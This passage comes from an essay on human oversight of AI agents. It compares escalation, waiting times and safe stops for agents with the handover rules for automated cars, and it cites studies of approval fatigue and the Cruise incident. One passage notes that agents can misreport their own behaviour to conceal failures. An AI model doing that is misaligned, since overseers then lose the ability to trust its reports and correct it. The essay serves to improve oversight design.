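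Staying aware is also harder with an agent than in a car. The overseer often has their own work to finish while the agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that this could become a feedback loop. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will reward confident summaries that are easy to skim.

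Mitchell and colleagues wrote a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from earlier kinds of automation. They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, and reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions, and its overseer has to follow a plan with many steps as the agent carries it out. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't prove that adaptation will fail. Data on how people behave with agents are more informative.

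### What people do when agents ask for approval

The most direct measurement comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an article about the company's coding agent. In a controlled study, 1,053 paid professional testers worked in a test environment with permission prompts. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

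The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. Their own code was not at risk, so real users may be more careful. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline comes from comparing different people at different points in a session rather than following the same people as they tire. Anthropic published the result in support of a commercial decision to replace most permission prompts with an automated check. Even if real users caught twice as many dangerous commands, they would still miss nearly three in four.

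Anthropic found that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. Most of the commands are harmless, so this rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But they reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they do engage with some requests. A plan covers the whole approach to a task, which users often have opinions about, while a single command may mean little to them. A quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips permission checks, which lets users avoid the prompts altogether.

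People supervise AI agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users no longer approving each step, but watching the agent and intervening when something goes wrong.

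This is plausible, but the data don't show how many harmful actions these users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much (17%). They watch and step in, as a Level 2 driver does, but this becomes impractical when the agent works for a long time. By early January 2026, one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 45 minutes. An overseer who has gone to a meeting by then is a fallback user, regardless of the product's term for them. The figures come from one company's customers, most of them writing software, so overseers in other jobs may behave differently.

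Carefully reviewing an agent's output does not seem to make people careful about approving its actions. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of the 105 who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 67% among the other developers, a difference small enough to be chance. Code review can't make up for unreviewed actions, because an action such as reading a file of passwords may leave no trace in the code.

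Developers who knew about the risks did not review actions more closely either. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy also tended to review requests less closely. The data are self-reported, and the sample was not meant to represent developers in general.

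Developers who inspected diffs, line-by-line displays of what has changed, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without proper scrutiny. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. Without that, people rely on substitutes. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, most of them at the researchers' own company. They found that some treated passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, which is a weak safeguard if the agent also wrote the tests.

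These findings change the sums on when an agent should escalate. The threshold from *Act or Escalate?*, *c_ℓ* / *c_w*, assumes that the person who answers gets it right. Suppose instead that the person catches only a share *r* of the wrong actions and never blocks a correct one. Escalation is then worth its cost when

*p* > *c_ℓ* / (*r* × *c_w*).

In the earlier example of a $5 check on a $5,000 payment, the risk of error at which the check becomes worthwhile rises from 0.1% to 0.6% if the overseer catches 17% of errors, and to 2% if they are so tired that they catch only 5%. Every needless request tires them further. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues on similar grounds that a policy of escalating more can be less safe.

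The better response is to raise *r* by cutting routine requests, so that people have attention left for the important ones. Experienced users seem to want this. In a survey of 21 of them for *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts a coding agent's autonomy, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and another two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Fewer check-ins also have a drawback, since 12 of the 21 worried about losing their own understanding of the code.

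### What a ready overseer needs

A ready overseer is reachable, competent, authorised, informed and not responsible for too many agents. A deployer can test each of these.

| Requirement | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Reachable | The overseer answers an occasional test message within the time limit |
| Competent | The overseer regularly does a sample of the task without the agent |
| Authorised | The overseer's account can stop the agent and reject its actions |
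| Informed | The overseer can explain what the agent is doing and what a refusal would lead to |
| Not overloaded | Answering requests takes up well under an hour of each hour |

A driver can control the car with the steering wheel and see the road through the windscreen. Someone overseeing an AI agent may have neither the authority nor the information needed to take over. For example, a clerk who receives an escalation about a bank transfer but has no right to cancel it can only forward the message.

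Giving the overseer accurate information is the harder problem, because they often see only what the agent presents. Mitchell and colleagues note that agents can give misleading reports of their own behaviour, including ones that conceal failures, and recommend checking an agent's summaries against the raw action log. A request about a changed bank account should therefore show the old and new account numbers directly from the payment software, next to the agent's explanation.

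A competent overseer understands the task as well as the tool. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for overseers of high-risk systems to understand what the system can and cannot do. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that governance frameworks give little attention to whether people can realistically meet such requirements at every decision. Their proposals include regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that spread long-running work over several people. They also propose that nobody who benefits from an approval should be an overseer. In the invoice example, this would exclude the manager who raised the purchase orders for the nine consultancy invoices.

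The limit on the number of agents has no equivalent in Regulation 157, which assumes one driver in each car. There is some evidence that overseeing several agents at once is hard. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 58% of developers found it very or extremely demanding to keep track of changes across files, sessions or agents. This finding doesn't set a maximum number of agents, because the workload depends on how often each agent asks a question and how long it takes to answer.

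Suppose a clerk oversees eight agents that each escalate three times an hour, and each answer takes two minutes. Answering them takes 48 minutes of every hour. Since the requests don't arrive at even intervals, several will often be waiting at once, and the clerk will be tempted to hurry. Ten agents would leave no spare time. A rule could cap the share of an overseer's time that requests take up, and require the deployer to add people or pause agents when the share exceeds the cap.

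### Checking readiness without intrusive surveillance

A car checks whether the driver is ready to take over by tracking their eyes and head. An employer could point a camera at its overseers all day, but many people would find that unacceptable in an office, and the footage would not show whether the overseers understood the requests. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a less direct measure, tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, but acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance. An employer could reuse the data to judge performance. The measure would also become less reliable once overseers knew about it, because they could leave a request open for a minute without reading it.

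Planted errors are a less intrusive test because they assess the overseer's work and need no data about their body or habits. The deployer occasionally inserts a request that the overseer should refuse, and ensures the action is blocked even if they approve it. Several tests are more informative than one. An overseer who catches 13.6% of dangerous requests, as Anthropic's testers did, has about a one in seven chance of passing a single test but only about a one in 400 chance of passing three in a row. However, planted errors use up some of the attention they are meant to protect, and an overseer who suspects a test may take a real emergency less seriously.

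One reply to the privacy objection is that vehicle law already accepts driver monitoring. Regulation 157 requires it in every car the regulation covers. In March 2026 the World Forum also adopted rules for systems that detect when drivers have looked away from the road for too long and warn them. The vote was 35 to 0, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026). These systems monitor people who are driving for themselves, so governments evidently consider monitoring acceptable even without automation.

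The precedent is narrow. A distracted driver can kill someone within seconds, which is not true of most people who oversee office software. The car checks only whether the driver was available during the last 30 seconds, and the immediate consequence of failing is a warning, while an employer's records can affect a worker for years. EU law also drops the requirement when nobody has to take over. A recital in the approval rules for fully automated vehicles, published on EUR-Lex, excludes them from driver availability monitoring.

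A rule for agents could follow the same pattern, requiring readiness checks only where the deployer relies on a person to prevent harm. These checks would preferably test the overseer's work rather than monitor the overseer with sensors. If an overseer missed a planted error, the deployer would give them a break, a change of task or more training, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, and would keep the result out of performance reviews.

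## Setting how early to ask and how long to wait

Even a driver who passes every readiness check needs time to put down a book, look up and work out what the traffic is doing. A fallback rule must therefore set how long before a problem the system asks the driver to take over, and how long it waits before acting without them. Regulation 157 gives the wait in numbers. The United Kingdom's 2024 Act describes what the time must be long enough for, and the 2026 UN rules leave much of this to the manufacturer's safety argument.

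### The sequence in Regulation 157

| Time since the transition demand began | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Gives a visual signal plus a sound or vibration, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | Strengthens the warning and includes vibration, unless the car is stationary |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimum risk manoeuvre if the driver has not taken over |
| From then until standstill | Slows down, but still lets the driver take over |

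The vibration matters because a driver wearing headphones and looking down may miss both a light and a chime. The stronger warning must continue until the demand ends, which happens only when the system switches off or the minimum risk manoeuvre begins.

During the wait the car may slow down, but it may not stop merely because nobody has answered. It can stop if something blocks its path. The United Nations text also says a car able to change lanes should not start a routine lane change if it knows it will have to issue a demand partway through. Otherwise the driver might have to take over while the car is between lanes.

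The 10 seconds are a minimum, so a manufacturer can choose to wait longer. Paragraph 5.4.2 separately requires the demand to come early enough for a safe return to manual driving. If a manufacturer's own tests showed that its drivers needed 14 seconds, it could hardly defend a 10-second wait by pointing to the minimum.

After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure, the car may begin to stop at once instead of giving the driver the minimum 10 seconds to respond. The failure of one sensor, such as a camera, does not normally count as severe, so the car must still wait. Manufacturers must declare in advance which severe failures will trigger an immediate stop.

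### How far the car travels

The distance from the demand to a standstill is the distance covered during the wait plus the braking distance:

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / (2*a*)

Here *v* is the speed in metres per second, *t* is the waiting time and *a* is the deceleration. Under Regulation 157, the car must aim to decelerate at no more than 4 m/s² during a minimum risk manoeuvre, though it may brake harder briefly to rouse the driver or in a severe failure. The results below assume a 10-second wait at constant speed.

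| Speed | Distance during the wait | Braking distance | Total | Time from demand to standstill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 167 m | 35 m | 201 m | 14.2 s |
| 100 km/h | 278 m | 96 m | 374 m | 16.9 s |
| 130 km/h | 361 m | 163 m | 524 m | 19.0 s |

The car must be able to stop before a planned event, so at 130 km/h it has to issue the demand at least 524 metres before its motorway exit. That distance rises to 705 metres if the manufacturer chooses a 15-second wait instead of 10 seconds, or to 687 metres if it keeps the 10-second wait but chooses gentler braking, at 2 m/s².

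Slowing down during the wait shortens the distance the car needs without giving the driver less time to respond. If the car slows from 130 to 90 km/h over the 10 seconds, it needs only 384 metres in total.

An unplanned event may leave less time than this. A car travelling at 130 km/h that first detects a closed lane 300 metres ahead would reach it in 8.3 seconds at constant speed, before the minimum wait is over. The regulation therefore keeps the system responsible for avoiding the collision. The system must be able to stop behind a blocked lane from any speed at which it operates, and it may do so while the demand is still active. If the car brakes at 4 m/s², it could hold its speed for another 3.8 seconds and then take 9 seconds to stop, giving the driver nearly 13 seconds before standstill.

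If the driver takes longer than the 10 seconds, the usual result is therefore a stop that a quicker driver would have avoided, rather than a crash. The stop can still be dangerous, since a car standing in a motorway lane is an obstacle to everyone behind it, but it is much better than the car no longer steering.

### Touching the wheel and driving well again

Whether 10 seconds is enough depends on what counts as taking over. A driver could pass Regulation 157's grip and gaze checks quickly and still not know a motorcycle is alongside.

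Several provisions allow for the fact that people don't drive normally as soon as they take the wheel. The system must be able to operate the wipers, lights and demister so that the driver can see clearly. After the system switches off, a corrective steering function may gradually reduce its support while the driver gets used to steering. If the driver's own input creates an imminent risk of collision, the system may weaken or suppress that input, and during an emergency manoeuvre it may delay the handover until the danger has passed.

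A proper test of the 10 seconds would therefore record both how long each driver takes to first take hold of the controls and how long it takes for their steering and following distance to become as steady as in their ordinary driving. A manufacturer that reported only the first time could make a short wait look safer than it is.

The spread of response times matters more than the average. If drivers took six seconds on average but one in twenty needed more than 10, a fleet that issued 100,000 demands a day would have 5,000 of them end in a minimum risk manoeuvre. A small trial could easily miss those slow drivers. With 20 participants chosen at random, there is a 36% chance that none is among the slowest 5%. It takes about 60 participants to bring that chance below 5%.

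The trial setting also matters, because volunteers in a driving simulator know that something is going to happen, unlike someone an hour into a film on a familiar motorway. A manufacturer can partly correct for this by making participants wait a long time before the demand and giving them something absorbing to do.

The draft guidance for the 2026 rules covers part of this. In proposals from the spring, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission says that test users should reflect the behaviour and skills of the people expected to use the system, rather than consist only of engineers. It also encourages manufacturers to show how they calculated the number of participants. But a companion proposal, on tests of the fallback response, removed references to user numbers and to statistical methods for choosing a sample size, and instead asks manufacturers to explain their choice of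 scenarios. Manufacturers do need to explain that choice, but testing a wide range of scenarios on a dozen people would reveal little about the slowest drivers.

### A duty without a number

Under section 7 of the UK's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if a vehicle has to be able to issue transition demands, the Secretary of State must set requirements designed to make the transition period long enough for the person "to prepare to assume, and assume, control". The section doesn't specify a number of seconds. The vehicle must keep travelling safely and legally during that period, give a further alert when it ends, and deal safely with a person who has not taken over. All of this applies so far as the Secretary of State considers it reasonably practicable.

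The separate mention of preparation is useful because it makes it harder to argue that the period may end as soon as a typical driver could grab the wheel. Preparation time also depends on what the person is doing. Someone with a laptop on their knees needs longer than someone listening to the radio, and a manufacturer could either lengthen the period or forbid the laptop.

The Act also requires that anyone who might legally be a user-in-charge can perceive the demand, with particular regard to disabled people. This could affect designs that satisfy Regulation 157, which allows a demand to begin as a light and a chime, with vibration added after four seconds. A deaf driver who is reading might notice nothing until the vibration starts, when six of the 10 seconds are left. A British regulator could reasonably ask for vibration from the start.

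Regulation 157 sets both a general duty to give drivers enough time to take over and a minimum period, and that combination seems better than either alone. An assessor can easily check a minimum, but a manufacturer may treat it as a target. The general duty adapts to different people and vehicles, but manufacturers cannot know whether they comply until somebody decides what share of drivers the period must be long enough for.

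### The 2026 rules and the October proposals

*A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary by the law firm Sidley, notes that the January draft of the global regulation sets qualitative performance requirements rather than objective, quantitative ones. For example, the system must detect and respond to objects relevant to its driving. A manufacturer would have to justify its waiting time in the safety case, and two manufacturers could choose different waiting times for similar cars.

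Sidley contrasts this with US federal vehicle standards, which by law must be specific and objective. The looser form has an advantage here because 10 seconds on a motorway is very different from the same time at a city junction.

By May, before the June vote, the working group had put deactivation, the process by which the system gives up control, on its list of items to amend or improve. In October, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council submitted the proposals on user engagement and gradual transfer described earlier. Other proposals in that set, which GlobalAutoRegs also summarises, concern the timing of the handover.

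The current text does not clearly define when a system-initiated handover begins, so the proposals specify that an advance notice does not count as the start. A car could then announce an exit several minutes ahead without having to stop the film the driver is watching. The change would also protect drivers by preventing manufacturers from counting a discreet early notice as part of the time allowed for taking over.

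Once the handover procedure has begun, the car would have to signal through more than one sense until the handover was complete or abandoned, and strengthen the warning if the person was not re-engaging as expected. The stronger warning would then depend on the person's behaviour, whereas under Regulation 157 it depends on elapsed time. A driver who is already sitting up and looking around might not need a stronger warning at four seconds, and one who hasn't moved might need it sooner.

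If the person started the handover, the car could abandon it and go back to driving instead of bringing itself to a mitigated risk condition, because no problem had prompted the handover. Whether the person or the system started it, the car would have to tell the person promptly that the handover was off, and why. Without that message, a driver might believe they were steering when they were not.

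When there is too little time for a handover, the same governments want the car to skip it and go directly to a mitigated risk condition. This is probably the most important of the timing proposals, because starting a handover that cannot be finished alarms the person for a few seconds without giving them a realistic chance to help.

None of these changes is in force. The proposals mention the time available for a transition but don't set a number of seconds, so they would leave the length of the wait to the safety case. The group that will continue the work planned its first session for December in The Hague.

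### The latest moment for an agent to ask

The calculation for the motorway exit works for any system that can foresee trouble. If *T* stands for a moment or a length of time, then

*T*(ask) ≤ *T*(harm) − *T*(wait) − *T*(stop).

An agent should ask early enough to wait the full time it has set for an answer and, if none comes, still stop safely before harm occurs.

Suppose an agent is processing data on a company's server. At 14:00 it works out that the disk will be full in 40 minutes. The shop's database is on the same disk and will then stop accepting orders. According to company records, 90% of overseers answer within 30 minutes. A safe stop takes five minutes, because the agent has to finish the current file, pause the job and check that the database still works. The latest the agent can ask is therefore 40 − 30 − 5 = 5 minutes after 14:00, or 14:05.

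If nobody has answered by 14:35, the agent starts stopping the job and finishes as the disk fills. One escalation in ten will end this way. An answer that arrives at 14:34 may also be too late if it takes 12 minutes to carry out, so the agent should pause the job before acting on it.

This schedule leaves no spare time, and the forecast could be wrong. The disk has 40 GB free and the job writes 1 GB a minute. If the job speeds up to 1.25 GB a minute, the disk fills at 14:32, before the agent would have begun its stop. A deployer should base the time of harm on a pessimistic forecast and have the agent recalculate it as the job runs.

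The agent may also notice the problem late. If it first checks the disk at 14:12, it can still ask, but it can wait only 23 minutes before it has to begin stopping. If it notices at 14:36, it has less time than a safe stop takes, so it should begin stopping immediately and tell the overseer. The October proposal for cars uses the same logic, except that a failed handover on a motorway can confuse a driver at a dangerous moment. A message to an overseer during a stop does little harm if it makes clear that the stop has already begun.

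Agents can often gain time by slowing down, as the car does. If the agent halves its writing speed at 14:12, the remaining 28 GB will last 56 minutes, until 15:08. This moves the latest time to ask from 14:05 to 14:33. Some problems go away in that time. For example, another program may clear out old files every afternoon.

Early requests are more often needless, which is an argument against always asking as early as possible. The proposed distinction between an advance notice and a demand could help avoid this problem. The agent could post a notice at 14:00 that needs no reply, and send the request only when the deadline approaches. An overseer who has seen the notice will probably answer faster, but the deployer should measure this rather than assume it.

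Just as the car strengthens its warning after four seconds, an agent that has had no response after part of the waiting time should try another channel rather than repeat the message. In the car's proportions, it would do this four-tenths of the way through the wait. For a 30-minute wait, that is 12 minutes, so the agent would send a message at 14:05 and have the company's alert system phone the overseer at 14:17. An office can use a different proportion, as long as the call leaves enough time for the overseer or a colleague to deal with the problem.

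### Time to understand a long task

Unlike a driver, an overseer has to reconstruct the situation from records, and the longer the agent has worked, the more there is to reconstruct.

Suppose an agent has taken 900 actions over six hours while moving customer records to a new system. It then asks whether two accounts with similar names belong to the same customer. Reading the log at four seconds per action would take the overseer an hour. The overseer will not do that, and may click "merge" after ten seconds because the names look alike. If the deployer measured waiting times only up to the first click, it would conclude that its overseers answer almost instantly.

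A deployer should instead measure how long overseers take to answer correctly, which it can do with the planted errors described earlier. The waiting time in the formula then includes the time to notice the request, understand the situation and decide. If these take 10, 15 and 5 minutes, a better alarm can shorten only the 10 minutes spent noticing.

How much the overseer needs to understand depends on what they are taking over. A British paper on remote support for automated vehicles, also in the GlobalAutoRegs collection, separates remote assistance, where a person supplies information while the system keeps driving, from remote driving, where the person drives. Most agent escalations resemble remote assistance. The overseer of the customer records needs to know about two accounts rather than all 900 actions. If the agent has broken down, whoever finishes the move by hand needs to know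 which records have moved, which have not and which are half done. A deployer should set separate waiting times for these two kinds of request.

Keeping the overseer informed before anything goes wrong also shortens the wait. In the spring, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and the European Transport Safety Council proposed guidance that an automated car should continuously give its user enough information to take over while it drives, for example through ambient lighting or changes in the dashboard's colour. An agent could keep a short status page that lists what it has finished, what it is doing and which of its changes somebody might need to undo. Ordinary software can compile the list of changes from the action log.

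### What an escalation message should contain

A transition demand can be very short because it always means the same thing, but an agent has to explain each request. For the disk, a message sent at 14:05 might contain the following:

| Part of the message | Content in the disk example |
|---|---|
| Decision needed | Pause the data job, or delete last month's temporary files? |
| Deadline | 14:35 |
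| What happens without an answer | The agent pauses the job at 14:35 |
| Current state | 35 GB free and falling by 1 GB a minute; nothing deleted so far |
| Evidence | The disk reading and the list of files, taken directly from the server |
| Effects of each choice | Pausing delays the sales report until tomorrow; deletion is permanent |
| What the agent doesn't know | Whether the finance department still needs the files |

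The decision and the deadline belong at the top because the overseer may read the message on a phone between meetings. The last row is easy to leave out, but it is often the most useful because it shows the overseer what to check. Here, one call to the finance department would settle the question.

If a request says that the agent will pause the job when no one answers, the overseer may decide not to answer. That is acceptable if pausing is harmless, and if it isn't, the deployer has chosen the wrong safe stop. Leaving the information out would be worse, because an overseer who wrongly assumed that the agent would wait indefinitely might put off answering.

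Requests also need to expire. Suppose the agent pauses the job at 14:35, and at 15:10 the overseer opens the old message and chooses to delete the files. The disk is no longer filling up, so the deletion would destroy data for no benefit. The agent should withdraw the request when it pauses the job, explain why, and ask again if it still needs a decision. This parallels the proposal that a car should tell the driver when it has abandoned a handover.

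### Actions too fast for a human answer

The formula sometimes gives a time that has already passed. If the time between the first sign of trouble and the harm is shorter than the waiting time plus the stopping time, even an immediate request leaves the overseer less than the full waiting time. When the harm follows within seconds, a person can't realistically prevent it.

How long an agent can safely wait for a human depends on what causes the harm. If the danger is the agent's own next action, the agent can usually hold it back. An agent that wants to pay a suspicious invoice can ask and then wait all afternoon, and the worst result is a late fee. A car on a motorway can't do this because it keeps moving while it waits. Deployers should have agents ask before acting wherever they can, so that the human can answer without time pressure.

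The difficult cases are those where events continue while the agent waits, or where the harm is done as soon as the agent acts. An agent that trades shares may face a price that moves in under a second. An agent negotiating with another company's agent may make a mistaken offer that is accepted before any person reads it. A wrong change to a firewall can cut off the connection the overseer would have used to answer. If an agent posts a password on a public website, strangers may copy it within minutes.

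Deployers can sometimes delay the harm, which may leave enough time for a person to step in. An email system can hold outgoing messages for 10 minutes. A software update can go to 1% of servers first. Deleted files can sit in a recovery folder for 30 days. A firewall can restore its old settings automatically unless somebody confirms the new ones within five minutes.

Where no such delay is possible, as with the share trades, the protection has to be in place before the agent acts. A person can set a maximum loss per day or a list of permitted trades, and ordinary software can enforce either one. The agent can still notify an overseer about each unusual trade, but the deployer should not count that message as a safeguard against the loss, because the trade will be over before anyone reads the message.

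## Specifying what the system does when nobody answers

When the waiting time runs out, the system has to act on its own. A car performs a minimum risk manoeuvre, which Regulation 157 sets out in some detail. An agent also needs a way to stop safely, but its tasks vary too much for one procedure to suit them all.

### The stop in Regulation 157

The system first chooses where to stop. The options in the United Nations text include an emergency lane, a hard shoulder, the road surface beyond the carriageway, the slowest lane and the car's current lane. The system must pick the one that reduces risk most, given the traffic, the weather and any failures. If the car can't change lanes, it stops in its current lane. If it can't detect the lane markings, it follows a path that suits the road and the surrounding traffic.

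The hazard lights come on as the manoeuvre starts, and the driver gets a visual signal plus a sound or vibration. The car then slows down, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4 m/s². If it is heading for the hard shoulder, it must normally wait three seconds before starting to change lanes. It may go sooner if the shoulder is about to end, if a failure makes waiting unwise, or if the lane change would be no riskier than a routine one. The indicator replaces the hazard lights while the car changes lanes. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the lane marking.

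A car that braked at the full 4 m/s² might stop before it reached the shoulder, so it will often have to slow down more gently at first.

The regulation lets the car disrupt other drivers slightly more during a minimum risk manoeuvre. A routine lane change must not make a vehicle approaching from behind brake harder than 3.0 m/s². In a minimum risk manoeuvre, the car only has to aim to keep that braking at or below 3.7 m/s². If the car is moving towards the shoulder or a slower lane, the gap between the two vehicles can also be half as long, which at 80 km/h is 11 metres instead of 22.

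Once the car has stopped, the system switches off. The hazard lights stay on until somebody turns them off, and the car can't move away without manual input. The driver can't use the system again until they restart the engine.

The rule after an emergency manoeuvre is looser. If the car brakes to a halt because someone has cut in front of it, it may drive off again by itself once the danger has passed. After a minimum risk manoeuvre, the original problem, an absent driver or a severe failure, usually remains, so the stricter rule makes sense. But requiring an engine restart is a weak safeguard, because a driver who slept through one demand could restart the car, stay awake long enough to pass the availability checks, and fall asleep again.

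### Late answers and severe failures

The driver can still take over at any time before the vehicle stops, in the same ways as during the transition period. The manoeuvre then ends, and the driver can continue without stopping.

After a severe failure, the car can skip the 10-second wait. The system may be unable to meet all of Regulation 157's requirements, but it must still aim to make a safe handover possible. Manufacturers may change how the driver takes over in such cases if they declare the method and an assessor examines it.

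Severe failure matters even more for agents, because the failed part may be the one that would plan the stop. If the AI model's hosting provider has an outage, the agent can't work out what to do next. The deployer therefore needs ordinary software outside the agent that can carry out a prepared safe stop without the model.

### The mitigated risk condition

The 2026 UN rules set out when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or exactly how it ends up, according to proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. Under the guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on. It could be in its lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space.

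These places differ greatly in safety. A post from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) discusses the same ambiguity in SAE's older term, "minimal risk condition", and suggests a hierarchy of stopping places. It runs from stopping in place or in an active lane, through narrow and wide shoulders and a parking lot, to the front of a hospital emergency department. The last example shows that the best place can depend on who is in the car, since an empty parking lot is a poor choice for a passenger who is having a heart attack.

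China's standard is more specific. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Level 3 car must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. The standard covers only new vehicle types in its first year, and all types from July 2028.

In October 2026 Canada proposed that the UN text should require a system to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach it. Manufacturers would then find it harder to defend a car that simply stopped where it was. In a paper summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom raised broader questions about what the condition means, how to assess its risk, whether the feature should switch off afterwards, and what duties follow. The paper covers stops caused by collisions, faults, departures from the operating limits, failed handovers and remote termination, where somebody disables the feature from outside the car.

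How a stop should end probably depends on which of these causes led to it. A car that stopped because heavy rain took it outside its limits could continue when the rain eases, but one that has hit something should stay where it is until somebody has checked underneath it. Another British paper from October points out that the rules don't provide for reactivating a feature after a fault clears. Regulation 157 relies on a driver to restart the engine first, which would not work for a taxi with nobody aboard.

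The regulation also deals incompletely with bad stopping places. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal on incident reporting, notes that the regulation does not define an unsafe location and that manufacturers do not have to report a stop merely because the location was unsafe. They also do not have to report conflicts during the manoeuvre if the car eventually reaches the required condition. In July the drafting group removed wording about the chosen location from the guidance. GlobalAutoRegs records that the group postponed deciding what to do when a stopped car's position may have contributed to a collision. A car could therefore stop just beyond a blind bend and still count as having reached its mitigated risk condition.

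### How a stop injured a pedestrian in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a car struck a woman in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi ran her over and stopped. It then pulled over with her pinned underneath, dragging her 20 feet (6 metres), according to Fortune (2024). She survived with severe injuries.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Exponent found that the system had misidentified the woman's location, the part of the car that hit her, and the car's own location, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The system classified the crash as a side impact and moved the car out of traffic, which would be reasonable after a minor side impact.

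Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles in November 2023 because, according to NHTSA, a car could try to pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still.

*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (Koopman, 2024), which analyses the two commissioned reports, explains that the software lost track of the woman after the other car hit her. The software then failed to detect that the robotaxi was dragging her, although her legs were partly visible to one of its cameras. Cruise could have avoided the dragging by making the robotaxi wait for remote confirmation before it moved again, or by keeping a safety driver on board.

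Pulling over relied on the same perception that had just failed, whereas staying still would have been safer even if the system could not locate the woman. A simple ranking of stopping places would still have favoured pulling over, because the roadside is usually safer than a traffic lane. After an abnormal event, a system should therefore need stronger evidence to move than to stay put.

Regulation 157 does not apply to city taxis, and even if it did, it might not have stopped the car from moving. It bans driving off after a minimum risk manoeuvre but allows a car to continue after stopping in an emergency manoeuvre. It also requires the system to comply with traffic law after any collision that a competent and careful driver would notice. The taxi would probably have broken that rule, but the rule provides no safeguard for when the system misreads the collision.

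The draft global regulation addressed this more directly by requiring the car to remain stationary after a collision unless a road safety agent, such as a police officer, directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the United States, objected that the requirement seems to depend on such people being nearby. In a remote area, a car with a dented bumper might block a lane for an hour. That would endanger other traffic, so the rule needs to let a person elsewhere check the car and authorise a short move.

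### Why a pause can leave an agent's task in danger

Unlike a moving car, an agent has no momentum when it stops issuing commands. If it is drafting a report, the deployer can let it pause, and the worst result is a late report. Pausing becomes a problem when the agent's earlier actions have left something unfinished.

If an agent pauses halfway through a database migration, for example, which moves data from one system to another, some customer records may be in both systems and others in neither. Staff might update an address in the old system while the warehouse posts a parcel to the outdated address in the new one. The agent may also have locked a table to prevent changes during the move, and leaving it locked can stop everyone else from working.

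An open financial position can lose money while the agent does nothing. Suppose an agent buys $500,000 of shares and plans to sell futures, a trade that would make money if the shares fell. If it pauses between the two orders, a 2% fall in the share price costs the company $10,000. To stop safely, the agent has to sell either the futures or the shares. It has to do this without an answer from its overseer, so the deployer must authorise one of those trades in advance.

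An agent that handles messages may cause harm by not sending one. Suppose it tells 4,000 customers that a shop will open on a public holiday, discovers that the date is wrong, and asks for approval to send a correction, but nobody answers. If it waits until the next working day, some customers will make a wasted journey. Sending the correction automatically is probably better, but only if the agent has reliable evidence about the opening hours, because otherwise the correction could also be wrong.

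These examples have the same difficulty as the Cruise crash. Tidying up can leave things safer than freezing immediately, but the agent has to know what has already happened. If it doesn't know, freezing is better unless the situation gets worse by itself.

### Preparing a safe stop

Deployers can make a safe stop easier by dividing the work at **checkpoints**, where the agent saves its progress and the work is in a consistent state. If nobody answers, the agent finishes or undoes the current step and stops at the nearest checkpoint. Frequent checkpoints leave less to clean up but slow the task down. Checkpoints also need to record what happened outside the agent, such as which payments the bank accepted, because a saved plan is of little use without that information.

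An overseer can undo an agent's reversible steps later, but sometimes only until a deadline. If a bank allows payments to be recalled until 17:00, an overseer who returns at 18:00 is too late. When the deadline is close, the safe stop may need to include recalling a doubtful payment. The deployer has to decide beforehand whether the agent should do this, because an unnecessary recall could leave a supplier unpaid.

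When the agent can't reverse an action, it may be able to offset the effect with a compensating action, such as a refund or a correction. Compensation rarely restores the original state completely. For example, refunding a mistaken charge doesn't cover the overdraft fee it caused. The compensating action can also fail, so the agent needs to check the result. Software should prevent the agent from issuing the same refund twice.

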